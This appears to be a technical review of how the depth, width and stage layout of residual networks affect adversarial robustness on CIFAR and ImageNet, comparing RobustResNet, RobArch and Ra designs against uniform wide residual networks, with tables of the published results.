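Networks with equal FLOPs can differ in training time and memory. WRN-A1 runs 70 of its 3×3 convolutions one after another, compared with 24 in WRN-28-10. The 70 convolutions produce about 1.8 times as many output values per image as the 24, and these values normally have to be stored for the backward pass.

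### Why a joint rule worked this time

The 2021 study had combined its best depths with its best widths and found nothing better than w10-10-4. In the December 2022 version of their paper, Shihua Huang and colleagues called that attempt unsuccessful. They still suspected that a joint rule for depth and width existed, because scaling the two together works well in ordinary training.

Much of the difference comes from which networks each group tried. All 25 combinations from 2021 kept a widening factor of 10 in the first two stages, so extra blocks always added compute instead of replacing channels. Their depth shares ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, only the lower part of the curve that the 2022 group measured, so the 2021 search could not have found the peak near 0.7.

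The 2021 combinations also reduced the last stage in both depth and width. Four of the five depth layouts had a single block there, and most of the width settings also narrowed that block. RobustScaling reduces the last stage's depth and width more gently. WRN-A1 still has seven blocks there, compared with five in WRN-34-10.

### How much the scaling rule adds by itself

The WRN-A networks use the same basic block as ordinary wide residual networks, so their lead over uniform networks comes from depth and width alone. Huang and colleagues plotted the networks' accuracy under CW40 as curves. WRN-A1 did better than WRN-70-16 (54.52%) and about as well as WRN-34-R (54.77%). WRN-28-10 scored 53.15%, so at about 5G FLOPs the rule gained around 1.5 points with half the parameters.

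Huang and colleagues estimate a somewhat higher gain, of about 2 points in the main paper and about 2.5 points under AutoAttack in the supplement. They did not publish AutoAttack scores for the WRN-A networks. The five wide residual networks with both scores on CIFAR-10 each scored 1.5 to 1.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW40. These networks therefore rank in the same order under both attacks, and the two attacks should give similar gains, so 1.5 to 2 points is a safer figure than 2.5.

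WRN-A1 divides capacity among the stages differently from WRN-28-10, and it is also deeper and narrower overall. Huang and colleagues also applied the depth and width ratios separately. At the smallest size, the depth ratio alone gave 5-5-2 blocks with a widening factor of 10 throughout. This network has the same number of blocks as WRN-28-10, and so uses the same compute, but two blocks are moved from the last stage to the earlier ones. The width ratio alone gave widening factors of 11-13-6 with four blocks per stage.

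According to the supplement, the full rule beat the depth ratio by about 2 points and the width ratio by about 1 point under CW40 for a small network. Since the full rule was only about 1.5 points better than WRN-28-10, moving blocks toward the input seems to have gained little or nothing at this size, while redistributing width may have gained about half a point. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded figures, but they suggest that most of WRN-A1's advantage came from its greater depth and smaller width rather than its smaller last stage.

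### The new residual block

Huang and colleagues also redesigned the residual block. Their RobustResBlock keeps the basic block's order of normalization, ReLU and convolution but has a bottleneck structure, in which a 3×3 convolution sits between two 1×1 convolutions. The 3×3 convolution is split into parallel groups, and within each group the output for one set of channels feeds into the next set. Finally, a squeeze-and-excitation module computes a scaling factor for each channel from its average over the image. In its usual form this module lowered accuracy under CW40 by 0.55 points, but with a shortcut added around it, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1 point.

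They added these parts one at a time to a network with the layout of WRN-70-16 and measured accuracy under CW40 on CIFAR-10. The bottleneck raised accuracy from 54.52% to 55.07%, the parallel groups to 55.53%, the links between channel sets to 56.94% and the modified squeeze-and-excitation module to 57.78%. The full block gained 3.3 points with the same number of blocks per stage.

The RobustResNets, named A1 to A4 after the settings above, combine the new block with RobustScaling. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs, for these networks and the uniform networks of similar compute.

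| Networks | CIFAR-10 | Gain | CIFAR-100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 → RobustResNet-A1 | 51.66% → 54.42% | 2.76 | 25.26% → 26.75% | 1.49 |
| WRN-34-12 → RobustResNet-A2 | 51.97% → 55.49% | 3.52 | 25.47% → 27.68% | 2.21 |
| WRN-46-14 → RobustResNet-A3 | 52.63% → 55.84% | 3.21 | 26.28% → 28.48% | 2.20 |
| WRN-70-16 → RobustResNet-A4 | 52.80% → 56.29% | 3.49 | 26.12% → 29.00% | 2.88 |

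According to the supplement, the block adds about 3 points, the scaling rule about 2.5, and the two together at least 3.5. The two gains evidently overlap, and a comparison of three networks at about 39G FLOPs, all trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, indicates by how much.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% |
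| Same layout, new block | 270M | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% |
| RobustResNet-A4: new layout, new block | 147M | 87.10% | 60.26% | 57.90% |

Once the network had the new block, changing its layout raised accuracy by 0.12 points under CW40 and lowered it by 0.22 points under PGD-20. With the basic block, the layout change gained 1.8 points, according to a label on the WRN-A plot, apparently for the same budget. At this size, nearly all of the extra robustness of RobustResNet-A4 therefore comes from the block. The layout reduces the number of parameters by 46% and slightly raises clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues published no such breakdown for the smaller networks, where the gains from the block and the layout may overlap to a different degree.

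The combined gain also varied with the training loss. Under CW40, it was 2.6 to 3.4 points with TRADES, 1.5 to 3.2 with MART and 4.7 to 7.3 with standard adversarial training. The 7.3-point gain is doubtful because it depends on a score of 50.52% for WRN-70-16. That is lower than the score of the much smaller WRN-28-10, although WRN-70-16 did better under PGD-20.

### Stronger training and extra images

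The group then used a stronger recipe, with 400 epochs of TRADES, a running average of the weights, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Without extra images, RobustResNet-A1 reached 59.39% under AutoAttack and RobustResNet-A4 61.10%. The group compared these with Rebuffi and colleagues' earlier results for uniform networks trained with CutMix, which were 57.50% for WRN-28-10 and 60.07% for WRN-70-16. The RobustResNets led by 1.9 points at the small size and 1.0 at the large one, down from 2.8 and 3.5 under the baseline recipe.

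The large uniform network benefited most from better training. WRN-70-16 was 1.1 points ahead of WRN-28-10 under the baseline recipe and 2.6 points ahead with CutMix. This fits the suspicion that the baseline recipe holds wide uniform networks back, and it means the baseline comparisons probably overstate what the architecture contributes at large sizes.

With 500,000 extra images, RobustResNet-A1 scored 63.70% under AutoAttack, against 62.54% for WRN-34-R, while using 3.5 times fewer parameters and 3.7 times fewer FLOPs. The 2021 group trained WRN-34-R itself, so the 1.16-point gap reflects a different training recipe as well as a different architecture. RobustResNet-A1 led Gowal and colleagues' uniform WRN-28-10, which scored 62.80% in the same table, by 0.90 points. All three scores are now well below the best on RobustBench, which as of April 2026 was 73.71%, from a WRN-94-16 trained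 with 300 million synthetic images.

Huang and colleagues said that their findings rest on experiments, and they offered no theory for their ratios. They wrote that RobustScaling can be applied to any architecture, but they tested it only on networks with three stages. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Robust Principles* that the usual residual networks for ImageNet have four stages, and that a fixed ratio for three stages does not determine how to divide capacity among four.

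## 2023: four-stage networks on ImageNet

Residual networks for ImageNet have a fourth stage and usually take images of 224×224 pixels, compared with 32×32 for CIFAR. Before 2023, the main evidence that a smaller last stage helps on ImageNet came from one pair of networks in the 2021 study.

ResNet-50, the standard starting point, has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. A stem before the first stage, consisting of a 7×7 convolution followed by a pooling layer, shrinks the image to a 56×56 grid. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a better layout with the same number of parameters, about 26 million. The best one they found has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks. The table gives the size of each stage in both networks, calculated from the layers. The totals include the stem and the classifier.

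| Stage | Grid | Output channels | 3-4-6-3: parameters | FLOPs | 5-8-13-1: parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56×56 | 256 | 0.2M | 0.67G | 0.4M | 1.10G |
| 2 | 28×28 | 512 | 1.2M | 1.03G | 2.3M | 1.90G |
| 3 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 7.1M | 1.46G | 14.9M | 2.99G |
| 4 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 14.9M | 0.81G | 6.0M | 0.37G |
| Whole network | | | 25.6M | 4.1G | 25.7M | 6.5G |

Each block after the first in any stage needs 0.22G FLOPs, but such a block in the last stage has as many parameters as four in the third stage or 16 in the second. Peng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters constant, so removing two blocks from the last stage allowed them to add 13 to the earlier stages. This increased compute by 59%, though their tables do not list FLOPs.

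### The search over depths

Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet in all. To make this practical, they used Fast-AT, which creates each training example with one gradient step instead of several. It takes 15 epochs and trains a ResNet-50 in under 13 hours. Its main weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the one-step attack but stays vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Peng and colleagues tested every network on the full validation set with PGD-10, a ten-step attack. The scores below are for a perturbation bound of 4/255.

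The experiments covered 36 depth patterns: eight with three stages, 22 with four, five with five and one with six. All of them kept ResNet-50's channel counts, and any fifth or sixth stage had the same width as the fourth. The 5-8-13-1 layout reached 33.33% robust accuracy, against 30.43% for ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher.

The next table groups the four-stage networks, including ResNet-50, by the depth of their last stage.

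| Blocks in the last stage | Networks | Average total blocks | Average accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 23.7 | 32.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 26.0 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 7 | 17.3 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 13.7 | 29.9% |

Networks with a shorter last stage were more robust, but most of them also had more blocks in total and so used more compute. Three networks have 18 blocks each and use equal compute. Of these, 1-1-15-1 scored 31.45%, 2-8-5-3 scored 31.70% and 10-2-2-4 scored 30.32%. At this size, a last stage of three blocks did as well as a last stage of one.

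The earlier stages mattered too. The 2-12-12-1 layout has the same last stage as 5-8-13-1 and the same total of 27 blocks, yet it scored 1.9 points lower. Peng and colleagues recommend that depth increase over the first three stages and that the third have more than three times as many blocks as the fourth. An earlier study had found a similar pattern in ordinary training. The four networks that follow this recommendation averaged 32.7%, while four others that have at least 22 blocks but don't follow it averaged 31.6% with slightly more compute. Following it seems to add about a point at similar compute, although this estimate comes from only eight networks.

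ResNet-101 can also be used to allow for compute. It has 3, 4, 23 and 3 blocks, 45 million parameters and 7.8G FLOPs, and it scored 33.90% after the same training. Linear interpolation between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gives about 32.7% for a network with 6.5G FLOPs. The 5-8-13-1 layout scored only about 0.7 points more than that, so most of its 2.9-point gain over ResNet-50 could come from extra compute, though it has 42% fewer parameters than ResNet-101. ResNet-101 also gives the last stage a smaller share than ResNet-50 does, because all its extra blocks are in the third stage, so the interpolation isn't a neutral baseline.

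### Three, five and six stages

The three-stage networks scored between 29.57% and 33.24%, about the same as the better four-stage ones. Peng and colleagues preferred four stages because the four-stage networks reached the top accuracy with much less compute. The best three-stage layout, 3-22-16, needs about 9.4G FLOPs.

But one of the three-stage networks, 3-4-20, needs no more compute than 5-8-13-1. It has 27 blocks, needs about 6.3G FLOPs and scored 32.95%, only 0.4 points lower than 5-8-13-1, with clean accuracy 0.3 points higher. About 90% of its parameters are in its last stage, a larger share than in ResNet-50, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that the last stage should be small. Both networks have most of their parameters in a deep stage at 14×14 and few or none in a wide stage at 7×7. On ImageNet, then, the benefit may come from replacing a few very wide blocks with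 many narrower ones, whether or not the narrower blocks are in the last stage.

The five-stage networks scored between 25.98% and 29.88%, and the six-stage network scored 20.00%. Peng and colleagues concluded that more than four stages make a network less robust. But each extra stage adds at least 8.7 million parameters, about a third of the budget. The six-stage network had only one block per stage and was still over budget at 27.4 million parameters. These networks were therefore much shallower, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of stages from the effect of total depth.

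### The distribution of width

Peng and colleagues also kept ResNet-50's depths and varied how fast the channels grow from stage to stage. ResNet-50 doubles them, while the other networks in the table use different growth factors, with widths chosen to give about 26 million parameters. The FLOPs are again calculated from the layers.

| Growth factor | Output channels | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
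|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1112-1112-1112-1112 | 19.9G | 56.77% | 31.08% |
| 1.5 | 512-768-1152-1728 | 7.7G | 57.17% | 32.04% |
| 2 (ResNet-50) | 256-512-1024-2048 | 4.1G | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 2.5 | 144-360-904-2264 | 2.9G | 53.89% | 30.33% |
| 3 | 88-264-792-2376 | 2.3G | 52.39% | 29.36% |

The most robust network used a factor of 1.5, which narrows the last stage by 16% and doubles the width of the first. Extra compute may explain part of the gain over ResNet-50, but not the whole pattern, because the network with equal widths was less robust than the best one despite needing more than twice as much compute. On CIFAR-10, the favoured layouts had a last stage narrower than the one before it. The last stage of the best ImageNet network was still its widest, but Peng and colleagues did not test a four-stage network whose last stage was narrower than its third.

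Changing the depths gave a higher score with less compute than changing the widths did. As in the 2021 study, combining the two did not help. Giving the 5-8-13-1 network a growth factor of 1.5 lowered its score from 33.33% to 32.83%.

Another width change worked better in combination. Peng and colleagues split each 3×3 convolution into two groups of channels and used the saved parameters to widen the network. This raised ResNet-50 to 32.09% and the 5-8-13-1 network to 33.94%.

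### Depth against width at a fixed size

To compare deep networks with wide ones, Peng and colleagues made the network deeper and narrowed it to stay at about 25 million parameters, keeping the proportions among the stages close to 5-8-13-1. All seven networks had a growth factor of about 1.5 and two-group convolutions.

| Blocks | First-stage output channels | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
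|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 768 | 7.1G | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 648 | 8.3G | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
| 4-6-10-1 | 576 | 9.7G | 57.08% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 512 | 9.8G | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 424 | 10.1G | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10-16-26-2 | 376 | 10.3G | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
| 20-32-52-4 | 272 | 10.6G | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

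Robustness rose with depth up to 8-12-20-2. From 4-6-10-1 to 8-12-20-2, accuracy at 4/255 rose by 0.8 points while compute hardly changed. This supports the CIFAR result that deeper, narrower networks are more robust at a fixed budget. The rise from 1-2-4-1 to 4-6-10-1 was larger, but compute also grew by more than a third.

The 10-16-26-2 network had the highest clean accuracy but was far less robust, especially at 8/255. Peng and colleagues attributed this to catastrophic overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of Fast-AT, so the benefit may end at a different depth with multi-step training. They chose 5-8-13-1 over the slightly deeper 8-12-20-2 because the deeper network's lower score at 8/255 suggested that its training was already becoming unstable.

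At 46 million parameters, the deeper network again did better than the wider one, after changes to the stem and the blocks. The deeper network, with 7-11-18-1 blocks, scored 42.06%, and the wider one, with 5-8-13-1 blocks, scored 41.43%, both with about 11G FLOPs. At 104 million parameters, the wider network did better. Widening the 7-11-18-1 network gave 43.81%, while two deeper alternatives gave 43.09% and 42.85%. The deeper alternatives also had two blocks in the last stage instead of one, so depth was not the only difference.

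### The width-depth ratio

In *Robust Principles*, published at the BMVC conference in November 2023, Peng and colleagues proposed a rule for networks with any number of stages. For a network with $n$ stages, they defined the width-depth ratio as

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$, and $W_i$ is the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions instead of a widening factor. In ResNet-50, these convolutions have 64, 128 and 256 channels in the first three stages, so the ratio is

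$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\right) = 32$$

For their redesigned ResNet-50, they list depths of 5-8-13-1 and widths of 36-72-140-270, which give

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{36}{5}+\frac{72}{8}+\frac{140}{13}\right) \approx 9$$

To find the best range, they randomly sampled networks about the size of ResNet-50, with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. Networks with a lower ratio tended to have higher clean and robust accuracy, except at ratios near zero, where training became unstable. The ratios of the most accurate 10% of networks at each perturbation bound overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5, which they recommend as the optimal range.

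The sum leaves out the last stage, so a 5-8-13-13 network would have the same ratio as a 5-8-13-1 network with the same widths. The ratio therefore does not test whether reducing the last stage improves robustness, which Peng and colleagues took as established from the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues. Because the ratio is an average, it also does not determine how to divide capacity among the other stages. It mainly measures how deep and narrow a network is.

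*Robust Principles* also counts channels inconsistently. Its largest redesigned network for ImageNet has the same scores as the largest network in *RobArch*, where the listed output widths imply 128, 256, 504 and 1,008 channels in the 3×3 convolutions. *Robust Principles* lists 64, 128, 252 and 504, exactly half. These are evidently channels per group, since the convolutions have two groups. Counting all channels, the redesigned ResNet-50 has a ratio of about 18, well outside the recommended range. The original ResNet-50 has ungrouped convolutions, so its ratio of 32 already counts every channel, and the fall from 32 to 9 exaggerates the change in shape.

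The recommended range probably also refers to channels per group. By that count, the 5-8-13-1 network in the depth-against-width table has a ratio of 12, and the 10-16-26-2 network that failed in training has a ratio of 4.4. Counting all channels would put the failed network at 8.8, inside the supposedly optimal range. Anyone applying the rule to ungrouped convolutions would first need to settle which count it uses.

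### The layout's share of the full gain

*Robust Principles* also gives the most reliable measurement of the new layout. Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the version with new depths and widths three times each, and tested each trained network three times. Average accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 30.59% to 33.87%, a gain much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10 points). The new version apparently includes the two-group convolutions. In *RobArch*'s single runs, changing only the depths gave 33.33% and adding the groups gave 33.94%, so grouping may account for about 0.6 of the 3.3 points. The new layout needs about 1.6 times the compute of ResNet-50.

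They then made three changes. Delaying part of the stem's downsampling and widening its convolution added 1.03 points, squeeze-and-excitation modules added 1.53, and replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smoother activation function, added 3.22. The full design, which they call Ra ResNet-50, reached 39.65%, a total gain of 9.06 points. The layout contributed 36% of that gain, although each contribution could depend on the order of the changes.

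The networks in the final comparison were trained with multi-step adversarial training and tested with AutoAttack at 4/255. The FLOPs in the table are calculated from the layers.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 4.1G | 63.87% | 34.96% |
| Ra ResNet-50 | 26M | 6.2G | 70.17% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 7.8G | 67.06% | 39.78% |
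| Ra ResNet-101 | 46M | 11.2G | 71.88% | 46.26% |
| WRN-101-2 | 127M | 22.8G | 69.30% | 42.00% |
| Ra WRN-101-2 | 104M | 25.5G | 73.44% | 48.94% |

The full design gained between 6.5 and 9.2 points. Compute alone cannot explain this, since Ra ResNet-50 beat WRN-101-2 with little more than a quarter of the FLOPs. The AutoAttack scores in *RobArch* are identical to those of the Ra networks at all three sizes, so the two papers evidently report the same training runs and do not independently confirm each other.

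Neither paper reports an AutoAttack score for the layout alone. The closest score is from a network in *RobArch* that has the new layout, stem and squeeze-and-excitation modules but keeps ReLU. It reached 41.44%, 6.5 points above ResNet-50 and 2.7 points below the full design. How much of the 6.5-point gain comes from the layout is unknown.

That intermediate network ranked between ResNet-50 and the full design after both Fast-AT and multi-step training, with similar gaps. This supports using Fast-AT to compare related residual networks, but Fast-AT can be very misleading for other designs. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with features taken from transformers, scored only 10.51% under PGD-10 after Fast-AT. With a training method suited to it, a ConvNeXt-T reached 41.60% under AutoAttack. Peng and colleagues attributed the poor Fast-AT result to differences in optimizer, learning rate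 and data augmentation.

ConvNeXt also shows that a network can be robust on ImageNet without a one-block last stage. Its stages have blocks in proportions such as 1:1:3:1, so the last stage is as deep as the first. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced ConvNeXt's stem with a convolutional one and reported the most robust networks across several ranges of parameters and FLOPs. They also changed the training scheme, so their results do not show whether a shorter last stage would have made ConvNeXt more robust.

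## 2023 to 2026: whether the gain survives training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and most experiments on stage layout trained only on those. Since 2021, the most robust CIFAR networks have usually also trained on images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. The extra images could change which architecture works best. If a smaller last stage helps because it has less capacity to memorize a small training set, its advantage should shrink when the training set is large. Having fewer parameters might even make the network less robust.

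### Generated images and overfitting

Wang, Pang and colleagues (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023) took an existing recipe and replaced its generated images with ones from a newer diffusion model, EDM. They generated images class by class, so each had a label. To make a set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinarily trained classifier scored highest. For larger sets, of up to 50 million, they kept every generated image.

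They trained wide residual networks with TRADES at a weighting of 5, SiLU activations and a running average of the weights. Real images made up 20% or 30% of each batch. An epoch was 50,000 images, regardless of the size of the training set. The recipe is still in use, for instance in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which trains on the same CIFAR-10 sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images.

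The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 after 400 epochs. Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on held-out training images.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

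Robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by nine points without generated images, and did not lower it with 500,000. Image quality also mattered. Training on a million images made with five denoising steps gave 57.78%, against 63.35% with 20 steps.

Accuracy rose little beyond a million images, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the network's limited capacity. Short training may be another reason, since a run of 400 epochs draws only about 14 million generated images, too few to go through the largest sets even once. With 20 million images, 2,400 epochs and larger batches, WRN-28-10 reached 67.31%.

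Generated images make extra capacity more useful, at least when it is spread evenly over the stages. In the 2022 study's baseline recipe, which used no extra images, WRN-70-16 scored 1.1 points higher than WRN-28-10. The difference was 2.2 points with a million generated images and 3.5 points with 50 million, although the two 50-million-image runs differed in length and batch size.

Generated images may also weaken an earlier objection to comparing wide and narrow networks at one TRADES weighting. With a million generated images, WRN-28-10 scored between 63.19% and 63.35% at every weighting from 5 to 8. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this test with a wider network.

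### The Ra networks on CIFAR

Peng and colleagues applied their ImageNet design to CIFAR and trained the resulting networks both with and without generated images. The supplement to *Robust Principles* lists the layouts. The FLOPs and last-stage shares below are calculated from those layouts, assuming the usual grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. The same calculation reproduces the published parameter counts.

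| Network | Blocks | Channels | Parameters | Share in last stage | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 160-320-640 | 37M | 76% | 5.2G |
| Ra WRN-28-10 | 14-16-3 | 128-256-512 | 37M | 37% | 9.8G |
| WRN-34-12 | 5-5-5 | 192-384-768 | 67M | 76% | 9.6G |
| Ra WRN-34-12 | 18-20-5 | 144-288-576 | 67M | 44% | 16.2G |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11-11 | 256-512-1024 | 267M | 76% | 38.8G |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | 30-31-10 | 216-432-864 | 267M | 51% | 60.5G |

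The Ra networks keep a uniform widening factor, so their channels still double from stage to stage, unlike those of w10-10-4 and the RobustScaling networks. Most of the added depth is in the first two stages. The last stage has about as many blocks as the uniform network's, but they are narrower. Peng and colleagues matched the networks by parameter count, and the Ra networks use 1.6 to 1.9 times as much compute as the uniform ones.

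The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy, with the uniform network first in each pair. The last column is the gain on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Size | CIFAR-10 | Gain | CIFAR-100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | WRN-28-10 | 48.45% → 51.96% | 3.51 | 23.64% → 25.14% | 1.50 |
| SAT | WRN-34-12 | 49.35% → 51.78% | 2.43 | 23.69% → 25.18% | 1.49 |
| SAT | WRN-70-16 | 50.19% → 52.13% | 1.94 | 23.99% → 25.17% | 1.18 |
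| TRADES | WRN-28-10 | 51.79% → 52.10% | 0.31 | 25.47% → 25.68% | 0.21 |
| MART | WRN-28-10 | 50.30% → 50.81% | 0.51 | 25.78% → 26.11% | 0.33 |
| 1M images | WRN-28-10 | 61.66% → 65.11% | 3.45 | 34.26% → 37.24% | 2.98 |
| 1M images | WRN-34-12 | 62.83% → 65.71% | 2.88 | 35.67% → 37.73% | 2.06 |
| 1M images | WRN-70-16 | 65.02% → 66.33% | 1.31 | 37.77% → 38.73% | 0.96 |
| 50M images | WRN-70-16 | 70.69% → 71.07% | 0.38 | not tested | |

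Across these three sizes, the gain shrinks as the network grows, both under standard adversarial training and with a million generated images. A smaller pair, at the size of WRN-22-10, gained 2.92 points with standard training, so the trend does not extend to smaller networks. The larger Ra networks are also closer to their uniform counterparts in shape and compute, so some of the decline may come from a smaller change in design.

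The effect of data is less clear. For models the size of WRN-28-10, the gain with a million generated images is about the same as with standard training on CIFAR-10, and twice as large on CIFAR-100. The recipe for generated images uses TRADES, so the TRADES row is the closer comparison. Relative to that row, the gain rose from 0.31 to 3.45 points, whereas it would be expected to fall if the Ra design helped mainly by limiting overfitting. For models the size of WRN-70-16, however, the gain did fall as the number of images rose, from 1.94 to 1.31 and then to 0.38 points.

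### Baselines, compute and the other changes

Some of the gains with a million images come from weak baselines. Wang and colleagues had trained the same two uniform networks with the same batch size and number of epochs, and got higher scores. Their WRN-28-10 averaged 63.35% on CIFAR-10 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, while Peng and colleagues got 61.66%. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but the activation function may. Wang and colleagues used SiLU in all their networks, while Peng and colleagues treat SiLU as part of the Ra design.

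| Ra network, 1M images | Gain over Peng and colleagues' baseline | Gain over Wang and colleagues' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.45 | 1.76 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 2.98 | 1.59 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The uniform network in the 50-million comparison has the same scores that Wang and colleagues published. The drop from 1.31 to 0.38 points therefore reflects both a change in data and a stronger baseline. With Wang and colleagues' networks as the baseline both times, the gain falls from 0.79 to 0.38. These gains are small and mostly from single runs, so they are weak evidence either that more data erodes the advantage or that much of an advantage remains at this size.

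The 50-million network has a larger lead under PGD-20, at 1.39 points. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested both networks with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss and found 73.87% for the Ra network and 73.45% for the uniform one. That lead of 0.42 points agrees with the AutoAttack result.

Extra compute explains only part of the gain at small sizes. Ra WRN-28-10 and the uniform WRN-34-12 need almost the same compute, and Peng and colleagues trained both on the same million images. The Ra network scored 2.28 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.57 higher on CIFAR-100, with little more than half the parameters. But this baseline also looks weak, because WRN-34-12 scored 62.83%, lower than the smaller WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained.

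A comparison with WRN-34-R has a more consistent baseline, because the two studies report nearly the same score for WRN-34-12 under standard adversarial training (49.35% and 49.18%). Ra WRN-34-12 scored 1.75 points higher than WRN-34-R and needs about 15% less compute.

None of these gains can be attributed to the stage layout alone, since every Ra network also has a new stem, squeeze-and-excitation modules and SiLU. Peng and colleagues separated the effects of these changes step by step only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adding only squeeze-and-excitation to WRN-22-10, in the form the Ra networks use, raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.75 points under standard training. The whole design gained 2.92 points at that size, so the layout, stem and activation together account for up to 2.2 points. Peng and colleagues published no breakdown for networks trained on generated images.

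### The current record holders

As of April 2026, RobustBench ranked these as the four most robust single networks on CIFAR-10, excluding networks modified after training. The parameter counts and FLOPs of the first two are calculated from their layers.

| Network | Blocks | Widening factor | Parameters | FLOPs | Generated images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 15-15-15 | 16 | 366M | 53G | 300M | 73.71% |
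| WRN-82-8 | 13-13-13 | 8 | 79M | 11.5G | 300M | 71.59% |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | 30-31-10 | 13.5 | 267M | 60.5G | 50M | 71.07% |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11-11 | 16 | 267M | 38.8G | 50M | 70.69% |

The first two come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They knew of the Ra result but chose ordinary wide residual networks because researchers commonly use them for this problem. The top places therefore do not show that uniform stages outperform reshaped ones.

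Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight uniform networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of different sizes and image quality. For a perfect image generator, their formula for the loss reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs. With high-quality images, the best use of a larger budget was to increase $N$ and $D$ at roughly the same rate.

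By this analysis, the earlier WRN-70-16 was too large for the data it was trained on. WRN-82-8 used about the same training compute on more images and beat the earlier model by 0.9 points with less than a third of the parameters. It also beat Ra WRN-70-16 with less than a fifth of the compute per image.

The formula has no term for the shape of the network. Bartoldson and colleagues convert a compute budget into $N$ and $D$ by treating training compute as proportional to $ND$, which works because all their networks divide capacity among the stages in the same proportions. Each parameter in these networks is used in about 145 operations per image. Each parameter in Ra WRN-28-10 is used in about 266, so the same conversion would underestimate its compute by almost half.

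Like the reshaped networks, WRN-82-8 is deep and narrow. Its depth share, as the 2022 study defined it, is 0.62, compared with 0.41 for WRN-70-16 and a best value of about 0.7 in that study. But WRN-82-8 was also trained on more and better images, so its success can't be credited to its shape.

MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, adds an operation before each activation function in a trained network. The operation replaces a value with its channel's average when the two are close, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.07% to 72.08% for Ra WRN-70-16 and from 73.71% to 75.28% for WRN-94-16. The uniform WRN-70-16 rose to 71.41%, which ranks it above the unmodified Ra network.

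However, the operation has no useful gradient near the average, which hinders AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. RobustBench also reports results under an attack that substitutes an approximate gradient: the modified Ra network fell to 68.94% and the modified WRN-94-16 to 73.10%, both below the original networks' AutoAttack scores. The 71.41% for the uniform network is therefore poor evidence that it can overtake the Ra design.

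The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench was a uniform WRN-70-16, with 11 blocks per stage, that Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images. It scored 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under a stronger attack. The CIFAR-100 list had no Ra network, and Peng and colleagues did not train one on 50 million generated CIFAR-100 images.

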